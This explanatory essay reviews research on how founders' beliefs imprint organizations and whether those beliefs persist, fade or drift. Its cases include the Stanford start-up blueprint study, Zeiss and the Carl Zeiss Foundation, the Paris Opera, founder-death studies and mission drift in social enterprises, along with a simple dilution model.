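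Some changes seemed to unsettle firms more than others. Firms that moved toward bureaucracy or autocracy tended to have higher turnover, while one firm that moved from bureaucracy to engineering had lower turnover than firms that stayed bureaucratic. Several of these comparisons rest on one or two firms, so they are little more than anecdotes.

The researchers also did not know when a blueprint had changed, only that it had changed by the interview in 1994 or 1995. A firm losing a quarter of its engineers every year might have changed its blueprint to stop them leaving, in which case turnover caused the change.

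### Did changing the blueprint triple the failure rate?

People often say that changing a start-up founder's blueprint triples the risk of failure. In a summary for Stanford's business school, Rigoglioso (2007) wrote that companies which altered the blueprint were "three times more likely to fail". The claim comes from the 2006 paper by Hannan and colleagues and is close to what they found, but the number is much less certain than the popular version suggests.

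The researchers tracked 154 firms after the first interviews, so the blueprint changes came before the failures. Twenty-eight firms failed, meaning they disbanded, disappeared without trace, or were bought in circumstances that commentators described as a failure. The researchers estimated the hazard of failure, which is the rate at which firms still operating fail in a given month, controlling for industry, revenue, venture capital and the state of the stock market, among other things.

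Firms that had changed only their blueprint had a hazard of failure about 3.3 times that of firms that had kept both their blueprint and their leadership. For firms that had changed their blueprint and also hired a chief executive from outside, the hazard was about 3.1 times as high. Tripling the hazard slightly less than triples the chance of failing in this range. If 10 percent of unchanged firms failed over some period, about 27 percent of firms with three times the hazard would fail.

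With only 28 failures, the estimate is also very imprecise. The paper's figures imply a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1.2 to 9 for firms that changed only the blueprint. The data are good evidence that these firms failed more often than others, but the rate could be slightly higher or much higher.

The evidence that changing the blueprint destabilizes firms more than replacing the founder is weaker still. Hannan and colleagues drew this conclusion after finding that hiring an outside chief executive while keeping the blueprint had no appreciable effect on failure. But only 18 firms in the sample had done this, and the confidence interval runs from about one-sixth of the normal risk of failure to almost five times that risk. Replacing the founder could also triple the risk, and a sample this small might not show it.

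The popular account is least accurate about whether firms list on the stock market. MIT Sloan's slides associate changing the blueprint with a lower probability of listing. The 2006 paper, which had more years of data, found no significant effect among 119 firms, 42 of which listed during the study.

After going public, firms that had changed only their blueprint grew in value about 5 percent less per month than comparable firms. Hannan and colleagues compounded this over three years and calculated that the unchanged firm would be worth about 5.8 times as much, which Rigoglioso's summary rounded to "nearly six times." The calculation assumes that the gap grows at the same rate however large it gets. In their own model, gaps in value close by about 2 percent a month, and including this lowers the ratio after three years to about 3.6. Both figures are extrapolations from 42 firms during the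 technology boom and crash.

The founders' choice of blueprint also seemed to matter. No firm founded on the commitment model failed, and these firms went public at more than three times the rate of engineering firms. But there were only about 11 of them, and even at the sample's overall failure rate of 18 percent, there was about a one in nine chance that none would fail.

### Firms already in trouble

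A firm that is running out of money may change how it manages people and then fail for lack of money. Blueprint change would then predict failure without causing it. Hannan himself told Rigoglioso that firms often changed how they managed employees to cut costs, and the interviews suggested that investors sometimes pressed for tighter controls during a financial crunch.

Financial trouble could have come before both the blueprint change and the failure, so measuring the change before the failure does not solve this problem. Hannan and colleagues gave several reasons to doubt this objection. They looked for anything that predicted which firms would change their blueprint and found only industry, revenue and age, which they had already controlled for. Interviewees gave no consistent account of why firms had changed. In the earlier work on turnover, controlling for layoffs, executive changes,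 and financial or legal turmoil had not weakened the effect of blueprint change.

They also pointed out that firms with changed blueprints were not worth less on their first day of trading. If these firms had been in worse shape, investors should have noticed and paid less for the shares. This is reasonable evidence about the firms that went public, but much less useful for explaining failure, because a firm near bankruptcy in 1996 was unlikely to go public.

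Revenue was the main direct control for a firm's commercial health, and it was a poor one. The researchers could find no revenue figures for 32 percent of the monthly observations and entered zero for them, reasoning that these firms usually had no revenue yet. The data also did not distinguish start-ups without revenue that had three years of cash from those that had three weeks. Some of the tripled hazard is probably due to trouble that began before the blueprint changed. Disruption from the change may account for the rest, and the turnover results show a plausible way for this to happen, but the study cannot separate the two effects.

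### Employment blueprints and ethical missions

Hannan and John Freeman had earlier developed the theory of inertia, which holds that organizations resist changing their core features, partly because such change raises their risk of failing. Their 1984 paper listed an organization's mission among those features, along with its form of authority, core technology and marketing strategy. If the theory is right, a company that abandons its founding mission should suffer much as one that abandons its blueprint does. People who joined for the mission would feel betrayed, and those with other job offers would leave.

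The Stanford project did not test whether founding conditions shape how a company later treats the public. It recorded how founders wanted to attach, select and control employees. A founder could hold any of the five blueprints whether the company made medical devices or missile parts, and the company could keep its blueprint while dropping every promise it had made to the public. Commitment in this research means an emotional bond with the company, which might make employees less willing to object if the company behaved badly.

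The data also do not show whether firms keep a commitment that costs them money, because the firms that kept their blueprints survived more often and grew faster in value. The researchers followed the firms for years rather than decades, yet about half of the blueprints had changed by the first visit. This suggests that a founder's belief does not last just because it was there from the start, although beliefs about hiring may be easier to give up than beliefs about right and wrong.

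### Habits from a former employer

Founders' blueprints draw on earlier influences. Second-hand imprinting means taking on an imprint from another organization or person that already carries it, and the Stanford interviews contain several likely cases. One founder who wanted a family-like company told Baron and colleagues that they had learned this from Hewlett-Packard, where Bill Hewlett still cooked hamburgers for the staff at the company picnic.

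Another founder, whom Baron and colleagues call Z, had worked at one of Silicon Valley's largest technology companies and named two former employers as influences on how she designed her own firm. Her first act as chief executive was to write an employee handbook. In the first year she also introduced written performance reviews and regular company-wide meetings. The firm had fewer than 50 employees and had grown little, so some of its systems were not yet fully in use. Turnover was low. Baron and colleagues speculated that founders from large companies hired people who were prepared for a large company, which would explain why firms that began as bureaucracies did not lose many employees as they matured.

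Whole professions may pass on their habits in the same way. About 42 percent of the medical technology and research firms began with the star model or something close to it, compared with under 2 percent of firms in other industries. Baron and colleagues noted that the star model resembles academic science, which many of these firms' founders and leading scientists came from. The scientists may have brought the model with them, but firms whose research depends on a few exceptional people might adopt it whoever founds them.

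Founders can also design a company to differ from a former employer. Some founders in the 1996 study cited a particular organization as an example of what they did not want their company to become. This makes second-hand imprinting harder to detect, because a firm founded in reaction to another may look nothing like it, even though the first firm shaped its design.

Damon Phillips studied something closer to a moral value in *Organizational Genealogies and the Persistence of Gender Inequality* (2005), which traced Silicon Valley law firms to the firms where their founders had previously worked. Founders who came from firms with a history of women in leadership were more likely to promote women to prominent positions in their new firms. They may have learned at the old firm to see this as normal, or the old firm may have attracted lawyers who already believed in promoting women.

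## How does a founding belief survive once the founders are outnumbered?

Anthropic had grown from seven founders to 5,300 employees by the time it listed its shares. In any company that grows like this, the founders soon become a tiny minority, and what most of the staff believe depends on whom the company hires and what those people learn after they arrive. A founding belief can reach them through the selection of recruits, socialization, routines, stories, vested interests, and legal rules that bind the founders' successors.

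### How each carrier works

A founding belief can survive through selection in hiring. Employers look for people who already share the founders' outlook, and such people are more likely to apply. This is the easiest way to pass on a belief, because nobody has to persuade anyone. But the supply of such people is limited, and a company that needs 500 engineers by spring may settle for anyone who can do the job.

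Recruits learn from their colleagues through socialization, partly by instruction and partly by noticing which behavior earns praise. Bryant cites research on family firms in which the founders' close shared history shaped the firms' values and goals. Most companies have no such history, and a manager with forty new people has little time to teach each of them.

A routine can outlast the belief behind it. Suppose the founder of a laboratory fears contamination and has every batch tested twice. Thirty years later, the technicians may test twice only because the form has boxes for two results. Perhaps nobody would then object if a manager dropped the second test to save money.

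Stories can preserve the reason for a practice. They also give employees an idea of what a founder would have done where no rule applies. But stories change in the retelling, and managers can enjoy telling stories about a founder's scruples without having those scruples themselves.

People with a vested interest in an arrangement defend it because they benefit from it. An inspector whose job exists because the founder cared about quality will probably argue for quality at every budget meeting, whatever she privately thinks. Her support may end if the company offers her a better job in another department.

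Legal rules can bind successors who disagree with the founders. A charter can stop them from selling the company, for example, and a court can enforce it. But such rules only help if someone has both the right and a reason to sue.

### Precision and calculation at Zeiss

*Mechanisms of organizational imprinting* (Becker, 2025) follows several of these carriers through the history of the German optics firm Zeiss from 1846 to 1990. Becker made six trips to the archives of Zeiss and its sister company, the Schott glassworks, and consulted several hundred internal documents. Carl Zeiss opened an optical workshop in Jena in 1846 and began making microscopes. In 1866 he brought in Ernst Abbe, a physicist at the local university, who later became co-owner and ran the firm after Zeiss died in 1888.

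He found that both men believed the firm should make instruments with extreme precision and design them by calculation instead of trial and error. Zeiss believed in designing by calculation before anyone knew how to do it. In 1850 he asked a mathematician to develop a theory of microscope lenses, but the mathematician died four years later without succeeding. Abbe had a working theory by 1872 and used it to redesign the firm's whole range of microscope objectives. Neither man had a blueprint for employment like those of the Stanford founders, but their ideas about making microscopes shaped the organization.

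Early decisions were the first of Becker's four mechanisms. Until the early 1870s, each craftsman built a complete instrument. Between 1872 and 1889 the firm grew from fewer than 40 employees to more than 350, so the owners had to divide the work. They separated design from manufacturing and created specialist jobs in calculation, drawing and measurement. Abbe later grouped these specialists into offices, and his successors added more. The firm had two calculation offices by 1899 and five by 1943. The head of a calculation office needs people who can calculate, so he will look for them when hiring even if he has never thought about the founders' reasons.

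Zeiss and Abbe also chose recruits and products to suit their beliefs. Zeiss's first employee, August Löber, shared his zeal for precision, and Abbe later said that Löber had directly or indirectly taught all the firm's optical workers. By 1903 the firm employed 24 scientists. When Abbe expanded beyond microscopes, he picked products that could build on the firm's existing scientific results. His successor, Siegfried Czapski, said that a product's expected profit mattered less than its scientific potential.

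The second mechanism was teaching. For two years Abbe questioned a new employee, Max Fischer, for two hours a day about his work, including the likely effect of each letter he wrote. Abbe stopped abruptly once he was convinced that Fischer would handle business as Abbe would. The sessions took roughly 1,000 hours, which no company could spend on every recruit, but Fischer became one of the firm's top managers.

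Becker's third mechanism was role modeling, in which later managers copied what they had seen Abbe do. Abbe had combined scientific work with manufacturing and general management, and the next generation of managers gave themselves similarly broad jobs. One of them, the physicist Rudolph Straubel, explained his involvement in so many parts of the firm by invoking "Abbe's spirit".

Becker retells a story about Carl Zeiss, though stories are not one of Becker's mechanisms. Around 1885, Zeiss silently inspected a worker's microscope stands on the shop floor, had the worker carry them to an anvil, and smashed them with a hammer. The worker then left the firm. Becker's source is a book from 1952, so people who had never met Zeiss could learn his standards from the story more than 60 years later.

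The formal rules came last, in the 1890s, when Abbe wrote the firm's statutes and a 58-page commentary explaining his motives. The statutes required at least one scientific expert on the management board and limited the firm to fields that closely linked technology with science. Abbe had been designing microscopes by calculation for two decades, and he described the rules as preserving what the firm already did. They probably worked partly because of this, since managers who did not believe in science could have met the board requirement by appointing one scientist and ignoring him.

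### Rebuilding after the war

Zeiss lost many of its employees and all its patent documents and technical drawings in the Second World War. When American troops left Jena to the Soviet army in 1945, they took 77 of the most important Zeiss staff with them. These people started a new company in West Germany and rebuilt much of the old organization, including its calculation offices and its measurement department. Department heads were again responsible for a product from research to sales, an arrangement that lasted until 1966. The new company also trained its workers to the most rigorous standards of precision, although relaxing them would have been easier in postwar conditions.

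The firm's recovery shows that a small group can preserve an organization's ways of working without its papers. It is weaker evidence than it may seem that an imprint can survive the loss of the people who carry it. The 77 were senior people whom the old firm had selected and trained, so the new company began with a high concentration of people who carried the imprint.

The part of the firm that stayed in Jena came under East German state ownership. Kogut and Zander found that the two companies were still patenting in much the same areas four decades after the split, with a correlation of 0.93. Becker argued that the legal force of Abbe's statutes could not alone explain the similarity, because East Germany had suspended them in 1948.

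The correlation may be only weak evidence of the founders' influence, though. Any two large optics companies would probably take out many patents in optics, and Becker gives no figure for an unrelated pair. The two companies also exchanged documents, experts and new developments until the East German government ended direct contact in 1953, according to a timeline published by the Carl-Zeiss-Stiftung, the foundation that owns Zeiss.

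Becker chose Zeiss partly because its features were already known to have lasted, so the case shows how a founding belief can persist but not how often one does. Precision also helped sell microscopes, so efficiency, the first of Stinchcombe's reasons for persistence, may explain much of what happened. Abbe did insist on high precision even when military customers cared more about price and ease of transport, but he may have been protecting the firm's reputation with its other customers.

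### Abbe's foundation

Abbe sought legal protection for the firm because he worried about what would happen to it after his death. According to ABDO's *Zeiss Company History* (2019), he wanted to avoid the fate of Joseph von Fraunhofer's optical institute in Munich, which was ruined when Fraunhofer's estate was divided. Abbe first planned to give his shares to the University of Jena, but legal obstacles prevented this. In May 1889 he created the Carl Zeiss Foundation with a charter of only 17 paragraphs. He transferred his shares and those of Zeiss's son Roderich to it in 1891, and the full statutes took effect in October 1896.

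Demel's *In Good Company?* describes how Abbe convinced his partners that a successful company runs best without personal owners. Without them, no heir or investor could make money by selling the firm. In *Ernst Abbe's scientific management*, Buenstorf and Murmann (2005) found that the statutes also set out Abbe's management principles, so they preserved some of the firm's routines as well as its ownership.

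The Carl-Zeiss-Stiftung's current statutes, which date from 2009 (English translation, Carl-Zeiss-Stiftung 2021), allow the foundation to sell shares in Zeiss only to protect the company from a threat to its existence, and only if every member of two of the foundation's bodies agrees. The foundation's administrators may amend the statutes only if changed conditions make a provision impossible or impractical to maintain, or if keeping it would clearly conflict with the founder's intentions. Any employee or member of the executive boards can challenge an amendment in court within a year, as can Abbe's descendants living in Germany, to the third generation. The administrators must announce each amendment to all of these people, and every employee receives a copy of the statutes, so many people have both the information and the right to enforce the rules.

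Employees have their own reasons to preserve a founder's rules. At Zeiss, Ernst Abbe introduced an eight-hour day when 14-hour days were common, according to the University of Jena's *Ernst Abbe*, and the foundation's statutes, which he wrote, included rules on pensions, pay and leave. An employee who had no interest in optical theory could still want to keep the statutes because they protected his pension. When the authorities in the Soviet zone first tried to nationalize Zeiss in 1947, employees petitioned for the foundation to continue in its old form. Becker credits them with blocking the attempt, although the state took over the firm the following year.

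Abbe's rules gave much less protection against a dictatorship. In 1933 Nazi officials installed a party supporter as the foundation's commissioner and abolished the rule requiring tolerance of employees' descent, religion and politics. The firm's managers complained formally, even though a local Nazi leader had threatened them with a concentration camp. Abbe's daughter, Grete Unrein, also opposed the changes, and the dispute led to a lawsuit against the regional interior minister. But the old statutes returned only in November 1945, after the regime had fallen, when the written text provided an exact record of what to restore.

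The rules have also loosened by legal means. Abbe permanently barred the firm from unrelated businesses, even as investments, but the current statutes require only that the companies operate "primarily" in areas that combine technology and science. After a dispute began in 2000 over how far to revise the statutes, a Stuttgart court confirmed that the foundation could adapt them to new conditions within the limits the statutes set. In 2004 the foundation turned Zeiss and Schott into stock companies but remained their sole shareholder. The statutes declare some clauses unalterable, but the ban on selling shares is not one of them. It has the same protection against amendment as the other ordinary clauses.

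### The founding of the Paris Opera

Abbe could base his rules on twenty years of practice, but most founders have to work with whatever their surroundings offer. Johnson used the founding of the Paris Opera to argue that founders choose what to take from their surroundings, and that some of their choices can last for centuries.

In 1669 the poet Pierre Perrin asked Louis XIV for permission to found an opera. According to the royal grant, which the Paris Opera has published in English, Italian academies performed operas, and their backers recovered the costs by charging the public admission. Perrin copied the academy and the paying audience but proposed to perform in French verse.

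Perrin needed the king's agreement for this choice. Louis XIV already used academies of painting, literature and science to glorify himself and spread French culture, according to Early Music America's *The Hothouse Origins of French Opera*. Another academy fitted his plans, while an ordinary theater might not have.

Perrin had little time to teach his successors or set them an example. His first production opened in March 1671. After a dispute with his associates he went to prison for debt, and he gave up his privilege to the composer Jean-Baptiste Lully, as the Paris Opera recounts. In March 1672 the king gave Lully a monopoly on opera throughout the kingdom. After Lully's death, the monopoly passed to heirs and then to buyers. Anyone who had bought it had good reason to defend it, whatever he thought of Perrin's ideas.

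The Opera survived the French Revolution, despite its luxury and its ties to the court. Revolutionary officials took away its monopoly but gave it special subsidies. In *Backstage at the Revolution* (2009), Johnson attributes the Opera's survival to its identity as a uniquely privileged symbol of French culture, which was established at its founding more than a century earlier.

Vick (2009), in a review also titled *Backstage at the Revolution*, found the history persuasive but suggested another possible explanation. The revolutionaries readily turned royal cultural institutions, such as the Louvre, into national ones. If they would have kept any royal institution that brought France prestige, the structure Perrin chose may have mattered less. Some of what lasted may also have come from Lully, who took over within three years of the founding.

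Even if Johnson is right, the Opera is a discouraging example for anyone who wants a founding purpose to last. The revolutionaries kept it open, and its luxurious style and special status survived, but its original purpose of glorifying the king did not.

### How growth dilutes a belief

A small model can illustrate how hiring changes what a workforce believes. The numbers are invented. Let *x* be the share of staff who hold the founding belief, *g* the yearly growth in staff, *a* the share who leave each year, and *q* the share of newcomers who come to hold the belief. Believers and others leave at the same rate. Then:

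next year's share = [(1 − *a*)*x* + (*g* + *a*)*q*] / (1 + *g*)

Suppose a hypothetical company has 100 people, 90 of whom hold the founding belief. Ten people leave during the year, including nine believers, so 81 believers remain. The company then doubles to 200 people by hiring 110. If 30 percent of the hires come to hold the belief, there are 33 new believers and 114 in total, and the share of believers has fallen from 90 to 57 percent. At the same rates, it falls to 42 percent in the second year and 35 percent in the third, even though no believer has given up the belief.

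The share eventually settles at 0.30, the same as the share among newcomers. Growth and departures determine only how quickly it gets there. Each year, the gap between the share and 0.30 shrinks to (1 − *a*)/(1 + *g*) of what it was, or 45 percent in this example. If the company grew by 5 percent a year instead of doubling, the share would take almost 16 years to reach 0.35.

Zeiss grew by about 14 percent a year between 1872 and 1889. If a tenth of its staff left each year, half of the remaining distance would have closed about every three years. That pace is much slower than in a company that doubles every year, and it gave Löber and Abbe more time to teach.

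So far, newcomers in the model have been equally likely to adopt the belief however many of their colleagues hold it. Suppose instead that *q* = 0.3 + 0.6*x*. Thirty of every 100 recruits arrive with the belief, and the others are more likely to adopt it when more of their colleagues hold it. The share now falls only to 0.87, 0.84 and 0.82 in the first three years, and eventually settles at 0.75, where 75 percent of newcomers also come to hold the belief and hiring no longer changes the share.

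This more hopeful result requires very effective socialization. When 90 percent of the staff hold the belief, 54 of the 70 recruits who arrive without it have to adopt it. If socialization were half as strong, with *q* = 0.3 + 0.3*x*, the share would settle at about 0.43. Better selection also helps. With socialization at its original strength, increasing the share of recruits who arrive with the belief from 30 to 35 percent would raise the final share by more than twice as much, from 0.75 to about 0.88, because the extra believers help to persuade others.

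Another assumption in the model is that believers are no more likely to leave than anyone else. But people who joined for the mission may be the first to leave if they think the company is abandoning it, as long-serving employees seemed to do when the Stanford firms changed their blueprints. The table shows where the share of believers settles if they leave at twice the rate of others, again with *q* = 0.3 + 0.6*x*.

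| Yearly growth in staff | All staff leave at 10% a year | Believers leave at 20%, others at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 10% | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| None | 0.75 | 0.33 |

When believers leave faster than other employees, growth affects both the share of believers a company eventually settles at and how quickly it gets there. In a company that doubles every year, most employees are recent hires, so it matters little who left. In a company that has stopped growing, the share of believers falls, but slowly. A share of 0.75 would still be about 0.58 after ten years without growth. A company could therefore keep its founding belief through years of rapid hiring and lose it gradually afterwards.

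The model's main omission is that it counts every employee equally, although some have far more authority than others. Abbe's two years of training Max Fischer changed the share of believers in a firm of more than 350 people by less than a third of a percentage point, but Fischer later helped to run the firm. Suppose ten executives have half the influence over a decision, the rest of the staff have the other half, and 30 percent of them hold the founding belief. Believers then have 65 percent of the influence if all ten executives also hold it, and 15 percent if none do. Replacing those ten people could change the company's decisions more than hiring several thousand others.

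## When do founding imprints fade or get overlaid?

Even an imprint that has lasted for years may weaken gradually, or a later influence may cover it while it stays in place, and outsiders can easily mistake one for the other. Suppose a founder's faith in science leads a company to spend 20 percent of its revenue on research when similar firms spend 10 percent. After a stock market listing, the figure falls to 12 percent. The founder's influence may have faded to a fifth of its original strength, or it may be as strong as before while new shareholders press for lower spending. If those shareholders later lost their power, spending would recover only in the second case. Something similar happened at Zeiss, where Abbe's rule of tolerance returned after the Nazi regime had suppressed it.

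### How fast do founding effects fade?

If a founding effect weakens at a steady rate, its size is:

effect after *t* years = initial effect × *r*^*t*

Here *r* is the share of the effect that survives each year. If *r* is 0.9, half of the effect is gone after about six and a half years, and 12 percent remains after twenty. A study of ten-year-old firms might therefore find a clear founding effect while a study of forty-year-old firms finds none, and both could be right. The effect is permanent if *r* is 1 and grows if *r* is above 1.

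Bamford, Dean and McDougall (2000) found that the effects of founding conditions and early decisions on new banks' performance weakened over time. Eisenhardt and Schoonhoven (1990), by contrast, found that the effects of the founding team and environment on growth strengthened over time among American semiconductor firms founded between 1978 and 1985. They identified 102 firms, of which 98 took part and 92 had sales figures, according to AcaWiki's *Organizational growth*. Firms grew faster if they had larger founding teams whose members had worked together before and differed more in their industry experience. The founding team affected growth more than later chief executives did.

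The effect of an imprint can grow without the imprint itself getting stronger. Suppose two firms each start with $1 million in sales, and the one with the better founding team grows by 40 percent a year while the other grows by 20 percent. The gap between them is $0.2 million after one year and about $2.9 million after five, even though the difference in their growth rates never changed. Early sales also pay for more engineers, who produce more sales. This is closer to path dependence than to imprinting.

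Both studies also measured performance, which is weak evidence of whether a firm has kept any particular feature of its founding. A firm can still be richer because of how it began long after it has dropped its original strategy.

### Leaving the founding strategy

In *Strategic Change: The Effects of Founding and History* (1989), Warren Boeker found that the characteristics of a firm's founding shaped its first strategy by helping to create an internal consensus around one approach. Conditions after the founding then affected how far the firm kept to that strategy.

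His other study of that year, *The Development and Institutionalization of Subunit Power in Organizations*, covered the power of different departments in the semiconductor industry from 1958 to 1985, a period that includes the industry's shift from military to commercial customers. Departmental power is closely related to strategy, because a powerful department can defend the strategy that made it powerful. For example, engineers who control the budget may keep a firm working on ambitious research when its customers want cheap standard chips.

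Poor results should weaken such a consensus, since they give its critics evidence. Change should also be easier for a young firm, which has had less time to build jobs and budgets around its strategy, and for a new chief executive, who has no past decisions to defend. A later paper, *Strategic change* (Boeker, 1997), found more strategic change at firms that were performing poorly. It also found more where the chief executive and top managers had been in their posts for a long time, so change may not need a newcomer. Long-serving executives may be more attached to the old strategy, but they also know whom to persuade and have the standing to do it.

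### What happens when a founder dies

Founders are usually the longest-serving executives, and many people assume that a company will move away from its founding ideas once its founders leave. Haveman and Khaire (2004) summarized earlier research in which organizations often changed their strategic orientation after a founder left, partly because the successor typically came from outside.

This pattern is hard to interpret because founders do not leave at random. In *New Firm Performance and the Replacement of Founder-CEOs*, Chen (2021) studied 4,172 Danish start-ups and argued that the worst and best performers were the most likely to replace their founders. Some of these firms were failing, while others had outgrown the founder's abilities. Either kind might have changed direction even if the founder had stayed.

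Kim and Kim (2024), in *Founder Turnover and Organizational Change*, dealt with this problem by studying founders who died prematurely. A sudden death removes a founder whether or not the company needed a change, so it is closer to an experiment than a resignation or dismissal. They used American census data from 1990 to 2015 on 33,000 start-ups, according to Rice Business' *Founder Turnover Can Leave Startups Stranded*. They compared companies that had lost a founder with nearly identical ones in the same region and industry that had not, and counted a company as changed if it moved to a new industry or location.

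Kim and Kim found that start-ups became less likely to change after losing a founder. The size of the effect is unclear because the two researchers' universities have published different figures. Rice Business reported that losing a founder reduced the likelihood of change by about 24 percent, while Knowledge at Wharton's *What Happens to a Business When the Founder Leaves* put the reduction at about 50 percent. The effect was stronger during recessions, and the researchers found no evidence that losing someone other than a founder made a meaningful difference.

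They concluded that founders tend to make change possible because they can bring together the people and money it requires. A company that stays the same after its founder's death may therefore be unable to change, rather than faithful to the founder's ideas. The recession result fits this reading, since companies most need to adapt in a recession but have the least money to do so.

The effect was weaker when the founder who died had more experience in the company's industry, which suggests that some of these founders had been holding change back. The researchers' example is Tim Westergren of Pandora, an online radio service that chose songs for its listeners. Westergren wanted to help people discover lesser-known musicians, and for years he refused to change this model while Spotify won customers by letting them play any song they liked. Pandora's founding belief survived but harmed the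 company considerably, and another company bought Pandora in 2019. Rice Business contrasts him with J. Willard Marriott, who started with a root beer stand, added hot food because root beer sold badly in winter, and later moved into hotels because many of his customers were travelers.

These results seem to conflict with the Stanford project, in which firms no longer run by a founder were much more likely to have changed their employment blueprint. One reason may be that investors who replace a founder often choose a successor to make changes, whereas a founder's death involves no such plan. The two studies also measured different things, and Kim and Kim's data would show no change if a company abandoned a founding promise but kept its address and industry.

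When a founder leaves, the company may also lose employees who remember what the founder wanted. In another census study, *The Evolving Impact of Founders on Startup Employee Retention*, Kim and Kim found that staff turnover rose significantly when founders left, and that it rose more in older and larger start-ups. This suggests that founders still matter to retention after a company outgrows the stage when everyone knows them personally.

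The first employees matter as well. *Early Joiners and Startup Performance* (Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2023) also used premature deaths, this time of employees who were not founders. The death of someone who had joined in the first year reduced a start-up's revenue and employment for at least ten years, while the death of a later recruit caused only a small and temporary decline. The study measured performance, not beliefs, but it suggests that much of what a company acquires at the beginning is lost when particular people leave.

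### Can a listing or merger leave a new imprint?

An imprint can also end abruptly instead of fading steadily. In Romanelli and Tushman's (1994) theory of punctuated equilibrium, organizations establish a pattern at their founding and then mostly keep to it. Under the theory, inertia is so strong that only a radical change to most or all of an organization's activities can break the pattern. Averaged across many firms, these abrupt breaks could look exactly like gradual fading. If one in ten of the firms that still followed their founding pattern broke with it each year, the average founding effect would shrink by 10 percent a year, as it does when *r* is 0.9, even though no firm had changed gradually.

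Marquis and Tilcsik argued that an organization can go through further sensitive periods after its founding, for instance when it lists on the stock market, merges with another company or gets a new leadership team. At these times old arrangements are in doubt and people with new demands arrive, so the organization is again unusually open to influence from its surroundings. It takes on a new imprint that overlays the old one without fully erasing it, a process called layering or, by some writers, sedimentation. OpenAI's 2025 restructuring and Anthropic's 2026 listing may both be such periods.

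There is good evidence that organizations change at times such as a listing or merger, and that some older features survive. In Beckman and Burton's study, a firm's founding team still predicted which managers it had when it went public. But such a period is sensitive only if what an organization takes on then lasts longer than what it takes on in an ordinary year, and there is much less evidence of that. Some researchers have assumed it, as Kriauciunas and Kale did for the ten Lithuanian firms in their sample that were older than Soviet rule. Their finding that Western help could modify a socialist imprint shows only that later influences matter.

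Studies of stock market listings have often examined the founder's influence rather than the market's. Nelson (2003), in *The persistence of founder influence*, compared the ownership and governance of founder-led firms with those of other firms at the time of listing. Because the comparison was made then, it can show what had lasted up to the listing, but not the listing's own lasting effects.

An imprint from going public is also hard to identify because the pressures of being listed persist. If a company becomes more concerned with quarterly profits after listing and stays that way for twenty years, continuing pressure from public shareholders can explain its behavior without any imprint. Temporary conditions in the year of listing would provide better evidence. For example, if investors accepted founders' shares with extra votes one year but not five years later, a researcher could check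 whether companies that listed in the first year kept a different attitude to shareholders even after giving up the extra votes.

### A social venture after its founders left

*Imprinting beyond the founding phase* (De Cuyper, Clarysse and Phillips, 2020) gives the most detailed account of layering. It is an ethnography, a study based on close observation of daily life, of a single social venture whose founders had left soon after starting it. The setting is useful because any of the founders' ideas that lasted had to do so through the remaining members and under new leaders.

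The researchers found that members passed on the founders' imprint from below, which they called imprint reinforcement. The venture was also open to a second imprint after its founding period, through imprint reforming and imprint coupling. As the names suggest, the first alters the original imprint and the second connects it to something new. Pressure from members and pressure from leaders interacted to produce what the researchers called a sedimented imprint, in which the founders' imprint lasted but its function and expression changed over time.

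In an invented example, the founders of a café hire only people who have been homeless, because they believe everyone deserves a job. After they leave, the staff insist on keeping the rule. A new manager agrees, but she begins to advertise it to customers and mention it in grant applications. Ten years later the café still follows the rule, but the rule now also brings in much of the café's money, and the manager might reconsider it if the grants stopped.

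De Cuyper and colleagues' study is good evidence that an imprint can change in this way, but it covers only one venture, so we can't tell from it how often this happens. Staff at a social venture probably joined because of its purpose, so they may defend a founding value more strongly than employees elsewhere would.

### What would count against imprinting?

If a founding value can change in both function and expression and still count as persisting, it is hard to say what would show that it had gone. For example, a grocer might give unsold food to the poor. Her successors might sell it cheaply to staff instead, and later managers might sell it to a company that turns it into fuel. They could describe this as loyalty to a founder who hated waste. A critic could reply that she cared about hungry people and that her successors abandoned them. The founder may never have had to decide which aim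 mattered more, because giving the food away served both.

*Historicizing Imprinting* calls imprinting a "conceptual attractor" in debates about early conditions and founders' influence. The concept's flexibility may be part of its appeal, but a theory that fits any outcome can't explain why one occurred rather than another.

Managers' statements about a founder don't settle whether the founder's imprint has lasted either. *Enrolling Deceased Founders in Times of Change or Discontinuity* (2025) notes that several studies have considered how people invoke founders to promote change. For example, a manager who wants to close a factory can claim that the founder would have done the same. When Rudolph Straubel explained his work at Zeiss by "Abbe's spirit", he showed that Abbe's name still carried authority, but not that he acted as Abbe would have.

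Researchers can make the claim testable by defining the imprint, and which changes would end it, before they look at what happened later. If the grocer's imprint is "the shop gives up money so that poor people can eat", the first sale to staff ends it. The imprint survives that sale if it is defined as "the shop throws nothing away", and ends only when the shop starts throwing things away. Either definition is acceptable, but a researcher cannot switch between them after seeing the result.

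An organization's conduct would be evidence against an imprint if it dropped a founding practice as soon as the practice became expensive and resumed it when it became profitable, or if a competitor with a very different founding behaved the same way under the same pressure. Neither observation would refute the theory as a whole, because the theory is only that some features of some organizations endure.

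A broader test would use many organizations and compare how well conditions in the founding year and in other years predict later conduct. Suppose a group of firms was founded in 1980 and their surroundings changed sharply several times over the following decade. If conditions in 1987 predicted the firms' conduct in 2010 as well as conditions in 1980 did, the past would still matter, but founding would not be a sensitive period. The same test applies to later periods, such as when a company lists its shares. If conditions in the listing year don't predict later conduct better than conditions two or three years before or after, there is no reason to think the listing left an imprint.

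## What has happened to social missions at other companies under commercial pressure?

Mission drift occurs when an organization's actions gradually move away from its stated social purpose. It can happen through a series of decisions that each seem reasonable, without anyone deciding to give up the mission. Social missions are vulnerable to drift because they sometimes require an organization to give up money that its owners or managers want.

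Mission drift often begins with investors. A company that must raise money every two years has to please its investors, who may care less about the mission than the founders do. Drift can also begin when a company expands into better-paying markets. A clinic for poor patients might open a branch in a rich suburb to fund the original one, and find ten years later that most of its patients are rich. New managers, perhaps recruited by the board for their experience in larger businesses, might know little about the mission beyond a sentence on the website. A takeover can bring all these pressures at once, because the buyer usually chooses the managers and sets the budget.

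### French enterprises that employ the jobless

In some organizations, mission and money conflict in daily work. Work integration enterprises hire people who struggle to find jobs, and give them training and wages that help them stay employed. *Managing Social-Business Tensions* cites Digital Divide Data, an information technology firm that has employed more than 1,500 people in Cambodia, Laos and Kenya.

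Battilana, Sengul and colleagues (2015), in *Harnessing productive tensions in hybrid organizations*, studied French enterprises of this kind using data from 2003 to 2007. They were interested in what they called social imprinting, a founding team's early emphasis on the social mission. Enterprises with more of it performed better socially, as one would hope. But they were also less productive, and lower productivity hurt their social performance. The whole effect of the founders' emphasis is therefore:

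total effect = direct effect + (effect on productivity × effect of productivity on social performance)

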